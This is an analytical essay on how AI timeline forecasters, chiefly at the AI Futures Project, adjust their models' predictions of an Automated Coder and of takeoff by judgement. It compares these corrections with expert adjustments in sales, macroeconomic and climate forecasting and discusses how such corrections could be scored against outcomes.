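For the new model, Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to account for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of data. He allowed less for flaws than he otherwise would have because the group had tested this model more thoroughly than the last one. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, and he raised the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

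Lifland's correction raised the 90th percentile by more than the year and a half he added to the median would suggest. Counting from the end of 2025, the model's median wait was about 4.9 years and its 90th percentile about 36, while Lifland's figures were 6.5 and 59. Adding the same delay to every run would have raised the 90th percentile to about 38 years (2064), and making every wait a third longer would have raised it to about 48 (2074). His correction therefore also gives extra weight to very late dates, as mixing in a pessimistic fallback would.

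Lifland corrected the takeoff forecast in the opposite direction, toward a faster takeoff. The model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence, the end point of takeoff, would follow the Automated Coder within one year, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. The chance of a takeoff lasting one to three years therefore rose from 17% to 30%, which accounts for most of the correction.

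This pattern follows from Lifland's reasons. The model omits hardware and economic automation, which can do little to speed up a takeoff that lasts only a few months. Such automation matters most in futures without what the group calls a taste-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI's growing skill at choosing and interpreting experiments is enough to make each doubling of research speed faster than the last. Only 38% of the simulations contain that loop. In the rest, progress depends more on additional computing power, which automated chip production could supply. Lifland also expected laboratories with vast amounts of AI labour to move to research that needs fewer experiments, a shift the model also omits.

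Lifland thought that unknown mistakes would, on average, make takeoff slower than modelled, just as they would delay the Automated Coder. But he judged that the known omissions, which pointed to a faster takeoff, were stronger. In January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a later milestone at which AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. The gap between the two medians was therefore about two and a half years in his forecast, compared with five and a half in the model. Treating the Automated Coder delay as general caution and adding it to the model's TED-AI date would give a median about three years later than Lifland's.

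### A correction that leaves the median alone

Kokotajlo ran the same model with his own parameters and got a median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder. He kept that median but widened the distribution on both sides, giving about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence by 2050.

He had plenty of reasons to move the median, some toward earlier dates and some toward later ones. His intuition, which he felt had served him well for a decade, was that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away. He also had private information that on balance suggested earlier dates. But he wanted to err toward later dates, which he considered more cautious, and he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend. With plain exponential growth in the time horizon and his other parameters unchanged, the model's date moved to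 2034. With exponential growth at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, it moved to 2030. Since he had strong reasons on both sides, the consistent response was to widen the distribution.

Kokotajlo also questioned how the model links the two stages. In its simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when the Automated Coder arrives early. He suspected that a late arrival might also be followed by an extremely fast takeoff, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. Reweighting the simulations can't capture this possibility. Kokotajlo drew a separate takeoff distribution by eye, moving some probability from slow outcomes to fast ones.

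In the December figures, his and Lifland's corrected medians for the Automated Coder were about two and a half years apart. One year of that came from their different parameters, and the other year and a half came from Lifland's correction. Most of their disagreement was therefore about factors outside the model, unlike the disagreement between Lifland and FutureSearch in April.

### Back to earlier dates in April 2026

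Three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The December announcement had given Lifland's median as mid-2032, so his forecast moved by one and a half to two years. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

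METR had re-estimated the time horizons on its new set of tasks and added recent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The forecasters had assumed that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of working time to one.

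A rough calculation shows the effect of these two changes. At one doubling every 5.5 months, the 47 months from the end of 2025 to late 2029 contain about 8.5 doublings. Cutting the requirement to a third removes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ of them, and the remaining 6.9 take about 28 months at the new pace. That gives the spring of 2028, close to his published median, although the real model is more complicated and its doublings don't all take the same time. About six months of the change comes from the lower requirement, which was based on one person's impression of one system.

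Lifland's corrected forecast in April was earlier than his uncorrected model output in December. One quarter's evidence had moved his forecast earlier by at least as much as his December correction for unknown flaws and data had moved it later. The December correction could still have been sound, since it allowed for faults in the model and the new evidence concerned the model's inputs. But the shift shows how much the forecasts depend on parameter values. The two-year revision was well within Lifland's stated uncertainty, as his 80% interval in December ran from 2027 to 2085.

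FutureSearch changed its forecast less in response to the same events. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters brought the date for a Superhuman Coder forward from 2032 to 2031. He still thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with governments were real, but he had begun to doubt that they would slow development so much. These factors partly overlap with those behind the April 2025 correction, so he was apparently reducing that correction. However, 2032 was the output of the firm's model in 2025, while its all-things-considered median was November 2033. If the new date is also all-things-considered, the forecast moved by two to three years instead of one. It is unclear from the post which comparison is right.

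### Three anchors in August 2026

By the summer the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in the time horizon as a way to forecast the Automated Coder milestone. Nobody could say which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. In August the group added coding uplift and company revenue as alternative anchors. Each forecaster chooses his own weights for the three, and the group gives uplift the most weight.

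A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. If $u_0$ is today's uplift, $u_{AC}$ the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and $d$ the time in which uplift minus one doubles, the wait is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date around May 2028. The threshold matters less than it does for the time horizon. The full model's median uplift at the milestone is 32, and using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months.

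Today's uplift matters more but is hard to measure. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would add about a year. In Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo corrected this doubling time twice by judgement before it entered the model. He first raised it to 3.5 months because the latest system was above the long-term trend, then to five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, who both thought the true figure was longer.

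The three anchors gave Kokotajlo almost the same date. So did a comparison of real events with the AI 2027 scenario, which suggested that progress was running at about three quarters of the scenario's pace. He therefore moved the model's distribution one month earlier and narrowed it slightly, whereas in December he had widened it. He described the three methods as independent, but they share a projection of effective compute, and he supplied the estimates for all of them. The group acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, but Lifland saw the simplified uplift model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

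Lifland again moved his Automated Coder forecast later to account for unknown flaws and for data, with nearly the same explanation as in December. He also again adjusted his forecast towards a faster takeoff, mainly because of automated hardware research.

The August version of the model corrects one known omission by simulating training runs. In earlier versions, a better algorithm improved the AI without any allowance for the time a laboratory needs to train a new system with it. The change makes very fast takeoffs less likely and takeoff somewhat slower overall. An unpublished evaluation by the company P-Zero Research pointed in the other direction, and led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

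### Halstead's adjustments

Brendan Halstead published his own parameters and corrections for the first time in August. With his parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

Some of the omitted factors he lists suggest earlier dates. In P-Zero's early results, one current system matched human experts in research taste on P-Zero's tasks, and he took this as a sign that human-level coding was nearer too. The model's investment projections dated from December, and he had since become more optimistic about spending. There were also rumours of an untapped gain from the first and largest stage of training. He weighed these against the possible bottleneck in AI's reasoning and trustworthiness, and against unknown factors, which he thought should move the median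 later. The cut of ten points is his net judgement, and he gave no separate figure for any factor.

One natural way to read the cut is as a mixture of the model with a more cautious fallback. If $w$ is Halstead's weight on the model and $f$ the fallback's probability of arrival by January 2030, then

$$0.7\,w + f\,(1-w) = 0.6$$

Many combinations of beliefs satisfy this single equation because it has two unknowns. The table lists some of them, with the fallback probabilities for 2035 that would then produce his second figure (taking "nearly 90%" as 90%).

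| Weight on the model | Fallback probability by January 2030 | Fallback probability by January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3% | 23% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 70% |

A forecaster who gives the model a weight of 0.80 mostly trusts it but would be pessimistic without it, while one who gives it 0.50 thinks it is as likely to be wrong as right and would expect much the same future without it. Both would publish 60% and 80%. If somebody found a fatal error in the model, the first would drop to 20% for 2030 and the second to 50%. The published figures do rule out a weight above about 0.86, because the model's share alone would then exceed 60%. Halstead may not have intended a mixture, since a delay in some of the simulations could produce the same two numbers.

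He applied his distribution for the Automated Coder by reweighting the simulations. If only the two probabilities determined the weights, runs that reach the milestone before 2030 would lose a seventh of their weight, runs that reach it between 2030 and 2035 would keep theirs, and runs that reach it after 2035 would count double. The correction's largest proportional effect is therefore on the late tail.

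For the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, Halstead changed the runs themselves. He gave each run a maximum length to represent automated hardware research, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A modelled seven-year takeoff therefore has a 25% chance of being shortened to two years, a 25% chance of being shortened to five, and a 50% chance of staying the same. He also gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months, to account for steps in real research that an idealised model may overlook. His example was the retraining delay, which the group had only just added.

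Halstead wrote that accounting for automated hardware would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely, but his caps only halve the chance of a takeoff longer than five years. Reweighting toward late arrivals can then restore part of that chance if late arrivals tend to have slow takeoffs. For example, if the model gives a takeoff of more than five years a 20% chance when the Automated Coder arrives before 2035 and a 60% chance when it arrives later, the overall chance is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.6$, or 24%. The caps lower it to 12%, and doubling the weight of the late arrivals raises it to 14%.

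### A change in what the forecasts are about

In August the group also decided that all its forecasts would from then on describe what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Since its first forecasts, it had left open whether the all-things-considered dates were meant to include the chance that governments or companies would slow AI down. Its supplementary material had implied that they were, but in practice the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They consider the new approach more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

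This makes the new forecasts easier to compare with one another but the old ones harder to interpret. The late tail of a December 2025 distribution may include some probability of regulation, depending on which forecaster drew it. FutureSearch's April 2025 correction is based largely on events that the new condition excludes, so comparing it with Halstead's would be misleading even for the same milestone.

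The August forecasts are also no longer fully all-things-considered. They correct for chip factories, data and mistakes in the code, but leave out political decisions that could matter more than any of these. The forecasters themselves take the possibility of a political slowdown seriously. According to the AI Futures Project's list of publications, it had released proposals for pacing American AI development through regulation less than two weeks earlier. To estimate when an Automated Coder will actually exist, readers have to adjust the published distribution for the chance and length of a slowdown. As of early October 2026, the group had not updated its timelines since 16 August.

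## When judgement improves on a model and when it does not

Nobody can yet check whether any of these corrections helped, because no Automated Coder exists yet. Forecasters in other fields have made similar corrections, and their experience gives some idea of which ones to trust. Sales planners and economists have corrected forecasts that could be checked within weeks or years, and climate scientists have corrected forecasts that reach decades ahead.

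### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in a 1954 book that simple formulas predict human behaviour at least as well as experts do, but his best-known example describes an exception. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows he has just broken his leg. The doctor should overrule the formula because it has no term for broken legs, which are too rare to matter in the data behind it. A forecaster who corrects a model for an unmodelled factor likewise claims to know something important that the model leaves out.

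Experts seem to be in that position less often than they think. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's later count of 136 studies, of which no more than 5% found the expert more accurate. Many such studies gave the expert and the formula the same facts, so the expert had little chance to know of a broken leg that the formula left out. But Jack Sawyer's 1966 review included experts with extra information, such as interviews, and found no evidence in their favour. A 1989 article by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, quoted on the website CogSci Summaries, offers an explanation: "clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

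False alarms can outweigh the gains from spotting real exceptions. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, 20 of which involve a broken leg, an unmodelled factor that makes the formula wrong. In the other 980 cases, the formula is right 80% of the time. An expert spots 18 of the 20 broken legs, but also sees an exception in 10% of the ordinary cases and reverses the formula there too. She gains 18 correct answers from the real exceptions and about 20 by luck, but loses about 78 that the formula had right. Her accuracy is 74%, against 78% for the formula alone. To beat the formula, she would have to raise false alarms in fewer than about 3% of ordinary cases.

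### More than 60,000 sales forecasts

In many companies a program forecasts sales by extrapolating past sales, and planners then adjust the forecast for events outside the sales history, such as a promotion. To find out whether these adjustments improve accuracy, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. The companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average, and outside the retailer the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*).

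Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Fildes and Goodwin explain that planners risk blame if a big change goes wrong, so they tend to make one only when they have reliable information about a coming event. The benefit came from that information, so inflating a weak adjustment wouldn't improve it. Many small adjustments seemed to serve only to show that the planner was doing something. Kokotajlo's one-month shift in August 2026 is small enough to raise the same doubt.

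Downward adjustments did much better than upward ones. Outside the retailer, more than a third of upward adjustments raised a forecast that was already too high. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. The researchers blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. Their measure exaggerates the harm somewhat, because a forecast of 200 when sales are 100 counts as a 100% error, while a forecast of 100 when sales are 200 counts as only 50%. The share of adjustments in the wrong direction doesn't depend on this measure.

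This suggests that AI forecasters should examine most closely any correction toward the outcome they or their colleagues would like to see, whether it moves the forecast date earlier or later.

The retailer's results looked far worse. Its planners' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The researchers found that the planners were often estimating how much stock would keep the shelves from running empty, rather than predicting sales, and calling this figure a forecast. Kokotajlo's wish in December 2025 to err toward later dates out of caution raises a similar problem. Caution is a reason to choose one plan over another, but it doesn't make a date more probable. If a forecaster mixes the two, readers can't work out the actual estimate or how much it was shifted for caution.

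Fildes and Goodwin also surveyed 149 forecasters, and 69% of companies claimed to record the reason for every adjustment. None of the four companies that the researchers observed did so effectively. The AI Futures Project records its reasons better than most businesses do, although it seldom says how much each reason contributed.

### Economists and their models

Economic forecasters routinely adjust their models' forecasts using their own judgement. Stephen McNees (1990), in *The Role of Judgment in Macroeconomic Forecasting Accuracy*, compared the adjusted forecasts of prominent American forecasters with the unadjusted forecasts from their models. The adjustments helped more often than not but tended to be too large, so these forecasters would have done better to apply only part of each one.

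*One Model and Various Experts* (Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser, 2011) uses unusually good data to compare a model's forecasts with the same forecasts after expert adjustment. The Dutch government's forecasting bureau publishes only the adjusted forecasts, so the researchers recreated the model's original ones for 1997 to 2008. The model's forecasts were biased for a range of variables. The experts' adjustments removed much of the bias and made the forecasts far more accurate, especially at short range.

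These experts succeeded where Meehl's clinicians failed, probably because they had real outside information, such as recent statistics and announced tax changes, and saw the same model go wrong in the same ways year after year. Fresh information loses value as the forecast reaches further ahead. That would explain why the experts' advantage was greatest at short range, but AI forecasters use their corrections mostly at long range.

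### Two climate forecasts with distant outcomes

In its Fifth Assessment Report (2013), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that under its highest-emissions scenario the world would be 2.6 to 4.8°C warmer in 2081–2100 than in 1986–2005. This range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the climate models' results, so it would have had a 90% chance of containing the actual warming if the models had covered all the uncertainty. The IPCC called it only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. The models share assumptions and code, so they can all be wrong in the same way, and they aren't a random sample of possible models.

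The IPCC left the central estimate alone and allowed for more uncertainty around it. If the distribution is normal and the probability is exactly 66%, the standard deviation becomes 1.7 times that of the models, so the allowance for unmodelled factors is about 1.4 times the spread of the models.

Later work supports the distrust but leaves unclear how much was warranted. Several of the next generation of models simulated faster warming than the historical record could justify, so treating their spread as a probability distribution would have been a mistake. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) combined models with observations and other evidence. For a similar scenario, it gave a "very likely" range (at least 90% probable) of 3.3 to 5.7°C above 1850–1900. The 2013 range was about 3.2 to 5.4°C on that baseline, so the 2021 report assigned a higher probability to a range of nearly the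 same width. The 2013 allowance may have been too generous, or it may have been right for what scientists knew then.

Models of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets represented some processes poorly, including several that might cause ice to collapse into the sea quickly. In *Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 experts to estimate how much the ice sheets would add to sea level. The researchers, who included Roger Cooke, weighted the answers with his classical model. For a world 5°C warmer, the median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 51 cm and the 95th percentile was 178 cm. With other sources of sea-level rise included, the 95th percentile exceeded two metres. The top of the IPCC's "likely" range in 2013 was 98 cm, although that is a less extreme percentile than the 95th.

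The IPCC used this elicitation in 2021, but only for a separate low-confidence projection. Its main "likely" range ended at 1.01 m, and it added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. Later research has weakened one reason for worry. *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet May Not Be Vulnerable to Marine Ice Cliff Instability During the 21st Century* (Morlighem et al., 2024) simulated the retreat of Thwaites Glacier and did not find the runaway collapse of ice cliffs that some scientists had feared. Researchers could study this without waiting until 2100 because the experts were concerned about identifiable processes rather than distrustful of ice models in general.

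### What AI forecasters have to go on

The useful corrections in these fields came from people who had specific outside information, saw outcomes soon, or corrected the same model many times.

| Forecast | Information outside the model | Wait for the outcome | Earlier corrections with known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sales | Promotions, price changes | Weeks or months | Thousands |
| Dutch economy | Recent data, announced policies | Months or years | About a decade's worth |
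| Ice sheets in 2100 | Processes that models represent poorly | Decades | None |
| Automated Coder | Data supplies, private results from laboratories | Unknown, probably years | None |

AI forecasters have some specific information, for example that the AI Futures Project's model omits automated hardware research. Lifland's allowance for unknown flaws is not based on a comparable fact. The best support for it is the history of earlier models, and in his own models the errors found in 2025 mostly made the dates too early. But other models have given dates that were too late. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier simulation of how AI automates its own development, had a median of around 2040 for transformative AI, and correcting some of its parameters moved the median to around 2030.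 On that evidence, an allowance for unknown flaws should widen a forecast more than it shifts it.

There is no feedback yet on the milestone itself. New measurements of the time horizon test one input to the models, but even these are hard to interpret. The 80% horizon was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, and 26 minutes for GPT-5, released on 7 August, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the simulation started with a 15-minute horizon on 1 April, and measured from that date the doubling time is about 5.3 months. (The AI Futures Project gives four months instead of 5.3, but it counts only 3.2 months between April and August, when there were 4.2.) Depending on the start date, the same two systems fit either the old, slower trend or a noticeably faster one.

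### Overruling a fitted curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines models. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was high quality. One complaint was that the forecasters had replaced a fitted curve with their own guesses.

The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that date by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores, which gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. But titotal found that the simulation never used this result. Instead, Lifland had entered an interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic one from August 2025 to November 2026.

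The AI Futures Project replied that its write-up had listed these dates, though not clearly enough, and that forecasters should adjust an extrapolation when they have reason to think it wrong. It gave two reasons for adjusting this one. METR had reported no record scores in the first quarter of 2025, so the curve was probably a little too fast, and Lifland thought the curve's range was too narrow. Lifland's own range follows from the second reason, and a one-year interval from so little data does look overconfident. Neither reason explains Jurkovic's range, which starts and ends before the curve's even though slower progress should have moved his dates later.

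The forecasters had also chosen the curve's ceiling. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI scores had almost stopped rising. Lifland objected that the fitted ceiling could not be right because reference solutions to the tasks already scored 1.0, about twice as high. The reference solutions' score is a real broken leg, a fact outside the fitted data that rules out the formula's answer.

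But it supports only part of what the forecasters assumed. They set the ceiling at 2.0, above the target of 1.5, which was the score of the best people. As titotal pointed out, with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target in the model. The reference solutions show that a score of 1.0 is possible, and human results show that higher scores are possible, but neither shows that AI will soon surpass the best people. The group later agreed that the RE-Bench stage served little purpose and dropped it.

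### Guessing what nobody has measured

A more general objection was that the models had too many free parameters for the 11 measured time horizons then available. To illustrate this, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves that matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on judgement. Lifland put a 45% chance on each doubling of the horizon taking less time than the last, while another forecaster, in *The practical value of flawed models*, reports setting that chance to about zero.

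The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that the data don't show which is right. It defended accelerating growth by arguing that planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes are much the same in all long projects, so going from 1,000 years of work to 2,000 should take less progress than going from one minute to two. Against this, titotal calculated that with the original settings the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, during which computing power, data and staff would hardly change.

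The objection also applies well below 1,000 years. At Lifland's median requirement of ten working years, a doubling takes about three and a half weeks under the same settings, even before AI starts to speed up research. The argument about skills may explain why doublings get easier, but it doesn't explain how a laboratory could train and release improved systems at that pace.

Another of titotal's tests was less damaging to the model than it looked, because its absurd result came from changing one number without changing another that depends on it. The test cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the accelerating curve still became infinite on the same date. Lifland replied that the doubling time depends on the level of ability, so a system that far behind should also start with much slower doublings. By that rule, it would need more than 150 years to reach a 15-minute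 horizon.

The two sides also disagreed about what to do with relevant factors that lack data. In titotal's view, adding complexity to a model requires justification, and there was little evidence to justify it in this one. Lifland answered that if he left such a factor out, he would still have to guess its effect afterwards. Putting the guess into the model lets other people see it and change it.

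The critique itself is evidence for his answer. By running the model backwards, titotal found that it implied AI had slowed research in 2022, an error caused by the interpolation bug. Nobody could have found a comparable mistake in an unexplained adjustment of a year and a half. Correcting the problems that titotal and Peter Johnson found, and a few that the group found itself, moved the median of Lifland's time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

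This kind of openness works only if readers can tell guesses from measurements. The AI Futures Project conceded that it had not explained the model well, and that a widely shared graph of time-horizon growth did not come from the model and contained a bug of its own. It has since added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

According to titotal, people should not base life decisions on a model that lacks strong theory or successful tests. Lifland replied that people can't avoid making assumptions about timing. Someone deciding whether to start law school already acts on some view of whether AI will transform the profession before the degree pays off. Lifland would rather use a flawed model with intuition than intuition alone.

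Meehl's evidence gives Lifland only limited support. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that even formulas with randomly chosen weights could beat expert judgement, provided each weight had the right sign, so a model can still be useful with guessed parameters. But their formulas were weighted sums, in which a wrong weight changes the answer only a little. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing a single guessed parameter can move the forecast date by two decades. Researchers had also checked the formulas in those studies against known outcomes, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of the Automated Coder. These results are a reason to build models and test them, but they are little help in deciding how far to trust a date from an untested model.

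### Whether a model only repeats its makers' intuition

Some commenters on the critique went further than titotal and argued that if forecasters choose both the curve and its parameters by feel, and small changes to these choices greatly change the result, they might as well draw the graph by hand. On this view, the model is evidence only of what some well-informed people believe, and readers who already knew their opinion learn nothing from it.

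Lifland admitted that he had probably tuned parameters toward his existing beliefs to some extent, though he had tried not to. But he said modelling had changed those beliefs. His forecast moved earlier at first, then somewhat later after the May 2025 update, and Kokotajlo moved his to 2028 largely because of the model. In the later reply, Lifland called his explicit models far superior to his previous, mostly intuitive estimates.

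The strong form of the criticism, that the model merely reproduces Lifland's opinion, fails because the model's results surprised him. People can hold views about doubling times and research speed that conflict with their views about dates, and a model exposes the conflict. But a surprising result does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate. Lifland first moved toward earlier dates because of a version of the model that still contained the interpolation bug.

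*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* also describes a better check. Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings would be at different horizons, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. They disagreed with his curve, which made doublings get easier too early, at horizons where he expected little acceleration. He found no better curve that was similarly simple, so he kept the old one but made each doubling 8% easier than the last instead of 10%.

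His intuition contradicted the curve, so the curve was not just that intuition written as an equation. He also knowingly left a flaw in the model. That flaw is a better basis for a correction than an allowance for unknown flaws, because he can rerun the simulation with a less simple curve and see how far the date moves.

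## Testing corrections against outcomes

To test whether a correction improved a forecast, someone has to wait for the outcome, score the model output and the corrected forecast on the same question, and compare the scores. Rerunning the simulation with a different curve would produce a new date, but it wouldn't show whether that date is closer to the truth.

### Scoring both forecasts

A common choice is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores zero, and the score becomes more negative as that probability falls. On average, forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they believe. If the model gives an event the probability $p$ and the corrected forecast gives it $q$, the correction changes the score by

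$$\ln\frac{q}{p}\ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad \ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if it does not}$$

Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. If one exists by then, his correction will have cost 0.154. If none does, it will have gained 0.288. It pays on average only if the true probability is below

$$\frac{0.288}{0.154 + 0.288} \approx 0.65$$

A single outcome provides little evidence about whether a correction improved a forecast. If a reader initially considers 70% and 60% equally good estimates, the Automated Coder arriving in time should make them favour 70% by only seven to six. If it doesn't arrive in time, they should favour 60% by four to three. A long series of similar corrections would be more informative, but luck would hide the benefit for some time. If the true probability were 60% every time, the average gain in log score would be 0.023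 per question with a standard deviation of 0.216, so it would take about 370 independent questions for the gain to reach twice its standard error. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers a tournament with 297 scored questions, in which some scores were still so close that noise could explain the differences. Larger corrections can be tested with fewer questions. If the true probability were 40%, a correction from 70% to 40% would need only about 40.

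The forecaster can score a distribution of dates by dividing the future into periods. Halstead also lowered the chance of arrival by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which gives three possible results.

| Automated Coder arrives | Model output | Corrected forecast | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 70% | 60% | −0.154 |
| From 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| In 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 20% | +0.693 |

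Most of the possible gain comes from the late tail, so a test limited to 2030 would miss most of what he changed.

Forecasts can also be scored before the event they predict happens. In April 2025, Lifland's time-horizon model gave a 10% chance that a Superhuman Coder would arrive by October of that year. None did, which lowered the model's log score by 0.105. His corrected forecast lost less because its 10th percentile was in 2026. The correction is therefore slightly ahead, by at most 0.105, but anyone who had simply expected a Superhuman Coder later would have the same lead.

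### What has to be on record beforehand

These tests work only if the forecaster publishes both full distributions, not just their medians, before the outcome, along with the exact question and any conditions. The model's code should be on record too. If someone later finds a bug, the test should still use the output as first published, because the allowance for undiscovered mistakes was meant to cover such bugs.

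When a forecast is worded vaguely, people can decide afterwards what counts as its coming true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction about powerful AI at all, but expresses disappointment that the company neither defined the milestone precisely nor said what should happen on the way to it. The post has to supply its own definition and puts the chance of meeting it at about 6%, though the same prediction might come true under a looser definition.

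The Automated Coder has a careful definition, but outsiders can't easily observe whether a system meets it, because it depends on what would happen if a laboratory gave up its human programmers. A laboratory may never try this. Somebody would have to judge from inside information, so the forecasters should name that person or panel in advance. They also need to keep judging old milestones. Lifland's 2025 correction was about the Superhuman Coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone, so the arrival of an Automated Coder wouldn't show whether that correction was right.

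### Substitutes for a distant outcome

Hindcasting tests a correction on a past period, so forecasters don't have to wait for the outcome. A forecaster could fit a trend to data up to 2022, use judgement to adjust its prediction for 2026, and score both versions today. Although the fit uses no later data, the forecaster can't set aside what they know happened after 2022. Someone who knows that laboratories found new training methods in those years will easily believe they would have allowed for them. Knowing the result can also affect which curve the forecaster chooses, even if the data end in 2022.

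The same leak affects language models, whose training data may contain the answers. Karger, Bastani and colleagues avoided it in ForecastBench, a standard test of forecasting systems, by using only questions about events that are still in the future when the systems answer. Scoring the forecasts then requires waiting for the events, so this approach suits events a few months away better than the Automated Coder.

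Near-term indicators are a second substitute. A forecaster who expects slower progress than the model predicts should also expect lower scores next year, and those scores will soon be known. But an indicator only helps if the two forecasts differ on it. In its 2025 study of how AI might accelerate its own development, METR asked people which findings would change their minds. They would have learned little from scores above human performance on RE-Bench, because many already expected AI to master the benchmark by 2027. Evidence that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month would have mattered more. Given such evidence, the median probability of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. However, this kind of evidence arrives late, when there is less left to forecast.

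Accuracy in short-range forecasts also seems to be weak evidence of who is right in the long run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. If people with such different views of the 2030s predict 2025 equally well, the 2025 results can't show whose view, or whose correction, is better. They also couldn't test a correction for a data shortage that begins in 2031.

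Lifland used a third substitute when he judged his 2025 correction against a newer model, which gave an even later date than his corrected forecast. That model used his own parameters, so the comparison wasn't independent. The standard of comparison has also changed since, because by April 2026 he had moved his forecast for the Automated Coder earlier by at least the size of the correction.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, encouraged accuracy on long-run questions through reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think carefully when no outcome is available. But it can't expose an omission that everyone shares, and it would penalise a forecaster who alone had noticed a missing factor.

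Forecasts can be checked for consistency without knowing any outcomes. In the follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median probability of transformative AI, under the same definition, was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The later deadline can't have a lower probability, so if the same people answered both questions, some of them contradicted themselves. Such a check can show that a forecast is wrong, but consistent forecasts can also be wrong.

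### How judgement about AI has done so far

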